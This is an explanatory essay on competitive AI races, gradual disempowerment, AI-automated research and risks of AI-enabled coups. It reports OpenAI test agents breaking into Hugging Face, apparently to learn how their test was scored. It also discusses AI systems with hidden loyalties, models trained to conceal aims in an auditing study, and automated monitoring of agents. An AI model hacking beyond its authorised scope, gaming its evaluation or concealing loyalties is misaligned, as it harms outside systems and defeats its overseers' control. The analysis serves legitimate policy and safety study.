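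The political theorist Langdon Winner examined the fear of runaway technology in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He argued that people adopt a machine for one purpose and then adjust their goals to whatever it does well. He did not think that machines had a will of their own. He read Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* as the story of a man who makes a powerful creature that does harm partly because he abandons it.

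The best-known evidence that inventions don't depend on particular people is a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time, published in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922). Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have applied electricity to railways. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway was not inevitable once railways and electric motors existed (quoted in Kelly, 2010). Alexander Graham Bell beat Elisha Gray to the patent office with the telephone by only a few hours, according to (Roughly) Daily (2025). Similarly, OpenAI and Anthropic both had capable chatbots in 2022.

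If Bell had never applied for a patent, the world would still have had telephones. But Ogburn and Thomas collected only inventions with more than one inventor, so their list cannot show how many had just one. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an essay sympathetic to the idea that inventions are inevitable, notes that the light bulb had 23 inventors before Thomas Edison, but concedes that proving inevitability would require rerunning history. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Robert Merton thought discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn their attention to the problem. That attention depends a good deal on who pays the investigators. Simultaneous invention therefore shows that one inventor's refusal rarely matters, but it doesn't show that a society would still get an invention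 if it stopped funding the research.

### Selection by competition

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, offered a better explanation in 2015 of why technology can seem to have a direction. He argued that it depends on the scale being studied. A historian who studies one factory sees engineers, managers and customers making choices. Over centuries and across many countries, however, economic and military competition favours societies that adopt useful technologies, even if nobody intends that result. A state that turns down an effective weapon may lose a war to one that didn't, or may adopt the weapon after seeing a neighbour lose.

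In the seventeenth century, for example, Japan's Tokugawa shoguns put gun-making under tight control. They could do this because they had ended the civil wars and no foreign power was threatening them. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed within a generation.

Dafoe's argument is a reason to expect that somebody will build any AI system that brings a large economic or military advantage. It is a much weaker guide to the timing, the safeguards or who may use the system. Governments can also change what gives competitors an advantage. In 1833, Britain barred children under nine from most textile mills, although they were cheap to employ, and it remained the world's leading industrial power for decades.

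### A race in numbers

Competition can also work much faster, by changing what each competitor thinks it can afford. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. It has five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much capability matters. When µ is low, a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety.
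- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

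Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, neither of which knows how capable anyone is, and suppose both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team drops to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 per cent. A win is worth about 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. It would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly riskier, which costs it 0.005. The cut pays, so the team makes it, and its rival does the same. They go on cutting until both reach 0.5, where the gain and the cost are equal. In general, the teams end up at:

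s = µ / (en), or s = 1 if µ is at least en

Two teams in this position have a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If both had kept to complete safety, each would still have won half the time with no risk of disaster, and its expected payoff would have been 0.5 instead of 0.25. But if only one team raised its safety, it would just be more likely to lose.

The formulas for other cases give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

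| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team in a field of five is unlikely to win. With the importance of capability set at µ = 5 and enmity at e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. Less enmity always reduces the risk, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

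"Racing to the Precipice" reports a surprising result: information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over its nearest rival divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1. This is worrying because the leading AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

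### What the race leaves out

The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows µ or e for real companies. The right value for n is also unclear. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence, but very few could pay to build a frontier model today.

The model's teams also choose once and race once. They cannot inspect each other, punish cheating or sign an agreement, although Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a way out. Later work adds some of these features. *To regulate or not* (2019) has a race of many rounds in which careless teams move faster but bear the risk themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that the careless team gets caught. If the careless team works three times as fast as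 its careful rival and is never caught, the careful team gets a quarter of the market. With an even chance of catching the careless team, the careful team's expected share rises to 62.5 per cent, before the cost of its precautions. Better inspection alone can therefore make being careful the better business decision.

Hidden information also has a different effect when firms compete repeatedly. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh studied two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Teams that race only once race less hard when they know less about capabilities, but these firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when capabilities are hidden, because each needs to see that the other is still holding back. Fudenberg and Koh also found that the firms can keep racing forever if the risk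 is low, but not if it is high. The intensity of the race therefore depends partly on the competitors' beliefs about the danger, which can change.

There is a little evidence of how people behave in such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices immediately brought faster progress and more money, but built up a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Participants' taste for risk did not fully explain their choices, which also depended on early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind. The participants were not running companies, and the risk fell only on the person who took it. An AI disaster would also hurt people who had no say, so real competitors may have even less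 reason to be careful.

### When AI systems do the work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which people lose control even if nobody wins the AI race and no AI tries to seize power.

The argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people moderately well, and gives two reasons. One is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. The other, less obvious, is that these systems can't run without people. American workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, so firms have to sell things that workers want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have a reason to educate their citizens and listen to them. An ideology that ruins its believers declines, which limits how harmful it can be.

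Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence weakens if AI does the work more cheaply. A firm that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. A government funded by taxes on AI companies needs its citizens less. People also can't count on one social system to protect them from another, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money to influence politics and public opinion. People might stay comfortable for a long time while deciding less and less, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy that AI systems use more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

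*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios take uninterrupted technological progress for granted. They also depend on competition displacing everyone who resists, so the argument is a faster version of Dafoe's. The same reply applies, which is that the law limits what competition can reward, and for now voters can still change the law. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that voters may lose that power before they use it. That worry is serious, but it is about timing and doesn't make the outcome certain.

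### AI research by AI

AI companies are probably further along this path than anyone else. In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research its model Claude does. It used Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

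The figure needs some caution, partly because AI was grading the work of AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude model rate how automated they were. The tasks that Claude leads may also be the easier ones. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) had argued that existing data may not reflect how far companies have automated their research, and that somebody should also measure whether oversight is keeping up.

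Anthropic's other figures are a better guide to oversight than the 26 per cent. About 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checked every action and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Fifty may be enough if the monitors pick the right ones, but people at Anthropic rely mostly on software to select what they review.

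METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI speeds up the company's own development. It estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up. METR's range for the true figure is 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). The estimate drops to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other laboratories' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Human researchers still direct the process and use AI mostly as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

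Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He may be right, but a race then gives each company a respectable reason to hide the evidence others would need to slow it down.

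Anthropic's leaders have asked Congress to limit how fast AI may improve itself. According to Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company's share filing describes the same process as an advantage that compounds and strengthens its lead. The filing also warns of the danger, so it doesn't contradict the request to Congress, but it shows how a company's leaders can sincerely fear a process and still have a financial incentive to continue it.

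### The break-in at Hugging Face

When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people lost control of AI without choosing to. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them and later paused some training, as Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

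METR investigated in August and thought the agents had attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. If so, they were pursuing a narrow goal by means nobody had approved, and had no plan to take power. The failure also differed from the one Kulveit and colleagues fear, because nobody had come to depend on these agents and OpenAI could stop them once it knew what they were doing. The incident is therefore only weak evidence that developers have lost control permanently, though it is good evidence that they can lose it for days.

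### Inevitability as an excuse

The AI Now Institute and other critics of the industry reject the idea that AI's course is inevitable. They argue that this idea benefits the people who promote it, because a company that presents its product as inevitable doesn't have to defend building it, and citizens who believe there is no alternative are less likely to demand one.

A claim that suits the speaker can still be true, so the speaker's interest is only a reason to check it. But believing that an outcome is inevitable can help bring it about. Merton observed that a public prediction may change what happens. Altman's belief that nothing could stop AI was one of his reasons for starting OpenAI. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the new laboratory raised n, the number of competing teams. Musk later left OpenAI and founded xAI, which raised it again.

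### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, made the most direct reply in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). She listed technologies that people could have pursued much further but didn't, including human cloning and genetically modified food.

Scottish scientists announced the first clone of an adult mammal, Dolly the sheep, in February 1997. Britain banned human reproductive cloning in 2001, and many other countries have also banned it. Chinese scientists reported cloning monkeys in 2018, so the technique can work in primates, but nobody has presented credible evidence of a cloned human baby. This restraint has lasted nearly thirty years, although the United States has no federal ban and nobody inspects fertility clinics worldwide.

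The pressure to clone people was never strong, however, and no government feared that a rival would do it first. Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 attempts, and most infertile couples had safer options. A country that cloned its best scientists would have to wait two decades to learn whether the clones were interested in science.

Large companies backed genetically modified crops, and farmers benefited from them. The European Union has approved almost none for cultivation, and many of its members ban even those. Farmers elsewhere now plant about 200 million hectares of them, and Europe imports modified soya to feed its animals. European voters controlled what was grown in Europe but had little effect on whether the technology spread elsewhere.

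Neither case involved nearly as much money or rivalry as AI does. Everyone held back from cloning because hardly anyone stood to gain, which also follows from Dafoe's argument. The crops were profitable, and they spread wherever governments allowed them. Grace's good answer is that people race only for things they want. If a certain kind of AI would probably kill its builders, there is no benefit in building it first, and competitors have more reason to stop than one would guess from the sums invested. This agrees with Fudenberg and Koh's result for high risks. But the danger would restrain companies only if the people who run them believed the risk was high, and they disagree about that.

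### No one, or no one alone

If one company stopped training and its rivals carried on, that would be consistent with no one controlling AI, but also with no one controlling it alone, which is what the heads of the laboratories say of themselves. The two claims differ about what would happen if all the main competitors agreed to stop and could check on each other. In the two-team race, the teams can remove the danger completely, but only if both are careful.

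The stronger claim is already true in a few cases. For example, nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. But nobody has shown that the claim is true of training the largest new models. That training takes tens of thousands of chips from a handful of suppliers, and only a few companies, nearly all in the United States or China, can pay for it. Only a small number of parties would therefore have to agree, and inspectors could look for large clusters of chips. Better algorithms and more chip makers would make an agreement harder to enforce each year.

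The two claims also have different implications for blame. If no one could control AI even by acting together, no one would be at fault for failing to. But if control is possible and shared, someone is responsible for each refusal to negotiate or admit inspectors. The governments and companies concerned have not yet tried a binding limit on training with working inspection. If they did and training continued anyway, that would be the first good evidence for the stronger claim, that even joint control is impossible.

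## Whether a small group could take lasting control of AI

No company or government controls AI alone in 2026, but a few people might gain control and might then use AI to stop anyone from taking it back. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) made a detailed case for worrying about this in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how very capable AI could change society.

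### Power without helpers

Even a dictator needs soldiers to obey him, officials to carry out his orders and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The troops they were counting on to storm the Russian parliament did not attack, and the coup collapsed within three days. Plotters have sometimes taken a country with a few battalions, but only when the rest of the army did not intervene.

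Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this protection. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a leader could replace anyone who might refuse an order. Strikes and civil disobedience after a coup would lose much of their force, because the new ruler could replace the strikers. He could even replace the people who had helped him.

The AI workforce could be very large. Davidson and colleagues start from a forecast that by 2030 the biggest AI company will have computers equal to about 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second each, with 40 per cent of that capacity in use, they would do roughly 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If an AI system needed as many calculations as a brain to match a human expert, the number of systems the company could run would be between:

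10²³ / 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ / 10¹³ = 10 billion

The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain does, and AI may need more computation than a brain to do the same work. But even the lowest figure is nearly eight times the 130,000 people who worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak.

A plot with fewer human helpers is also easier to keep secret. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, a secret that ten people know has about a 0.1 per cent chance of coming out within 25 years. This assumes that the AI systems don't give the plot away, for example by refusing to help or leaving records that an auditor finds.

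### Loyalty and access

Davidson and colleagues describe three developments that would make a coup easier. One is AI workers that answer to a particular leader rather than to the law. For example, a president might insist that military AI systems put his orders first. He could do this openly, and his lawyers might find a legal basis for it.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to work for their owner while serving somebody else. Davidson and colleagues think company leaders are the most likely to arrange this, especially once AI does most of the work of building new AI and no employee has to know. Each generation of systems could pass the loyalty on to the next, until systems used by an army had it too. In experiments, researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but there is no public evidence that a company leader has done this for personal benefit.

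Finally, a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. Outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from caution. For example, Anthropic held back its Mythos model on safety grounds, and for part of that time its staff had a model that few other people could use.

None of this requires planning decades ahead. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotter would start out wanting somewhat more power and go further when he saw an opportunity. He might sincerely believe that holding back would lead to catastrophe. They make no claim about how many leaders would try.

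### How likely it is

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), an article for Forethought's newsletter by a writer who posts as nonplus, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there is only an even chance that both assumptions hold, the risk from these routes is about 11.5 per cent.

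More than half of the 23 per cent involves a head of government. In one of the two most likely routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, and its ruler would not need to overthrow anyone at home. In the other, the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. This would combine command of the army and police with the best AI systems.

Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent. According to nonplus, the main reason the figure is not higher is that the company's own government could notice its growing power and intervene. The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline is good evidence that the American government can stop a company. It is less clear that officials would notice in time, because a leader who had built a secret loyalty into the AI would be hiding it from them.

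The numbers combine gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings about narrower questions, and nonplus gives wide ranges. Splitting a question into parts can make a guess more careful, but it also multiplies errors. Suppose a coup requires four things to happen, each with an even chance. The chance of all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. If each step has a 40 per cent chance, the result is under 3 per cent, and at 60 per cent it is 13 per cent. Two people who disagree only mildly about each step can therefore reach answers that differ fivefold. The total will also be too high if the model leaves out an obstacle, or too low if it leaves out a route to a coup.

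Other writers are much more pessimistic. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* argues that current trends will more likely than not lead to stable autocracy, and includes a simulation in which the time for preventing this runs out around 2027, though its author expects parts of the argument to be wrong. *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* argues that superintelligence would by default produce a global dictatorship no matter who built it, because whoever controlled it could defeat any opposition. These writers are not all estimating the same thing, since an autocracy may have thousands of powerful people in it. The ranking of routes may be more useful than the 23 per cent total, because the ranking could be right even if the total is badly wrong.

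### Concentration that nobody plans

*Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), a profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes two ways besides a coup that a few people could end up in charge. Some people might become so rich that they could sway governments or ignore them. Or most people might lose the ability to understand what was happening and act together in their own interests. The three could reinforce each other. For example, someone who seized a government could use it to get rich and to control the news.

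A small group can grow rich without plotting to. Hadshar argues, as Kulveit and colleagues do, that governments would have less reason to look after their citizens if AI companies paid most of the taxes. But Hadshar worries that a few people will keep control, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that people in general will lose it.

Her profile includes an invented scenario in which the American government, afraid of losing to China, puts all AI development under a council of nine in 2029. A company called Apex gets three seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies pay most federal taxes. The president proposes to block a merger that Apex wants, but drops the idea when the council's models forecast that doing so would cause economic collapse. By 2035, the executives could seize power openly but have no need to. They built systems that favoured them, but the race with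 China and the government's decision to merge the projects gave them the opportunity. Someone looking back at how much these few people gained might still conclude that they had planned it all along.

Elections could continue even if a small group took lasting control of AI. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a future in which voters get richer and elect whichever candidate offers them the most, while a handful of people settle foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. In *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a post about her profile, Hadshar says the profile does not represent a consensus. Experts disagree about whether to worry more about a deliberate seizure of power or about economic forces, and about whether a company head or a head of state is the greater danger.

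OpenAI also employs people to study the problem. Dean Ball, who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies, joined the company to lead its Strategic Futures team, according to Axios (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). On 20 August, OpenAI published an essay by Ball on its website, in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), with a note that the views were his own. Like Davidson and colleagues, he argues that rulers have had to bargain with their people because they needed them, and that machines could end that need even if people still voted.

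Ball wants a balance of power rather than the greatest possible decentralisation. He thinks no company or small group of companies should control the economy, but that power is also badly balanced if any malicious person can easily harm millions. He also wants people to be able to trace an AI system's high-stakes actions to a responsible person or organisation, while keeping the right to use AI anonymously in many settings. He admits that his principles conflict and leaves the question of how to weigh them for later work. That omission matters in an essay by an OpenAI employee because readers can't tell how much power he would consider too much for OpenAI.

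### Rivals, delays and dangerous remedies

Almost everyone would lose from such a seizure of power, including most people who are powerful now. A company head who attempted one would face other companies, his own government and foreign states with nuclear weapons. The leading AI companies are close in capability, so his rivals would have nearly as much help from AI as he did. The danger is therefore greatest if one developer pulls far ahead. A company that improved its models twice as fast as its rivals would add six months to its lead in half a year. But rivals are also using AI to speed up their research, and the speed-up at any one company may fade.

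Rivals also have to notice the attempt and agree on what to do. They are much more likely to resist a general who seizes a television station than a company whose advice officials have gradually stopped questioning.

The slow spread of technology is another obstacle. Armies buy equipment slowly and will probably be careful with autonomous weapons, so a plotter would need human soldiers for many years. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave an even chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but put full automation of human occupations at 2116. The 69-year gap between two similar questions suggests that neither date is reliable, and expert panels have mostly underestimated AI progress since. Slow adoption protects a country well against disloyal robots in its army, but less well against a few people who keep a very capable system to themselves, because the system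 could help them with strategy or hacking before any army had adopted it. War, or fear of it, might also make governments adopt AI faster.

Measures meant to make AI safe may also be dangerous if they concentrate power. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons or attack computer networks. But he warns that a handful of private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who may work on the most advanced AI. He proposes a shared research programme, open to many scientists and with enough resources to compete, rather than openness at any cost.

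The technologist Ramez Naam (2026) goes further in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*. He thinks concentrated power is the greatest risk from AI, and that several competing companies are much safer than one, especially if people can also download capable models. He would like everyone in the field to use each other's AI systems to check one another. Naam says he would change his mind if he believed a single model could by itself pose a real risk of human extinction. Barnett believes roughly that about future models, and so favours strict controls. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how dangerous one model could be. Davidson and colleagues take a middle position, advising governments not to merge AI development into a single project unless other risks make it necessary.

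### What outsiders could see beforehand

Plots are usually revealed by internal documents, but these tend to surface decades later, and by then a group with lasting control could have destroyed them. Outsiders would do better to watch for conditions that make a seizure of control possible. A government might buy all its military AI from one supplier, or order systems that put a leader's commands above the law. A company's internal models might become far more advanced than anything it sells, while fewer and fewer of its staff are allowed to use them. Unplanned concentration of power would show up in public statistics, such as the share of taxes that AI companies pay. Most of these signs could have innocent causes.

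Some safeguards would make the signs easier to read. Davidson and colleagues want companies to share their most capable systems with several independent groups, and Hadshar suggests giving the best AI to several branches of government. In her scenario, the president had no equally good model to check the council's forecast of economic collapse. But sharing also gives more people dangerous abilities, and it achieves little if every branch uses one company's systems and those systems all have the same hidden loyalty. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise governments to buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

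Auditors can look for hidden loyalties in AI models, but they may need more than a customer's access to find them. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would and could not see its training data, failed. A company with much better AI than its auditors could hide an aim more skilfully, so even full access might not be enough. But the experiment is a good reason to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which companies have not quite done so far.

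Rules on lawful use would give outsiders a standard to check against. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone stage a coup, evade security or insert a secret loyalty. They also want governments to ensure that no single person directs enough military AI to take over. But these rules depend on who decides what the law allows. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and an appeals court accepted that it could reasonably fear a model that refused. An army has good reasons to want weapons that always obey, but such weapons would also help someone plotting a coup.

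Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. Making the safeguards public would make it harder to remove them unnoticed. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training. Because the promise was public, outsiders could compare the new policy with the old one and question the company's leaders about the change.
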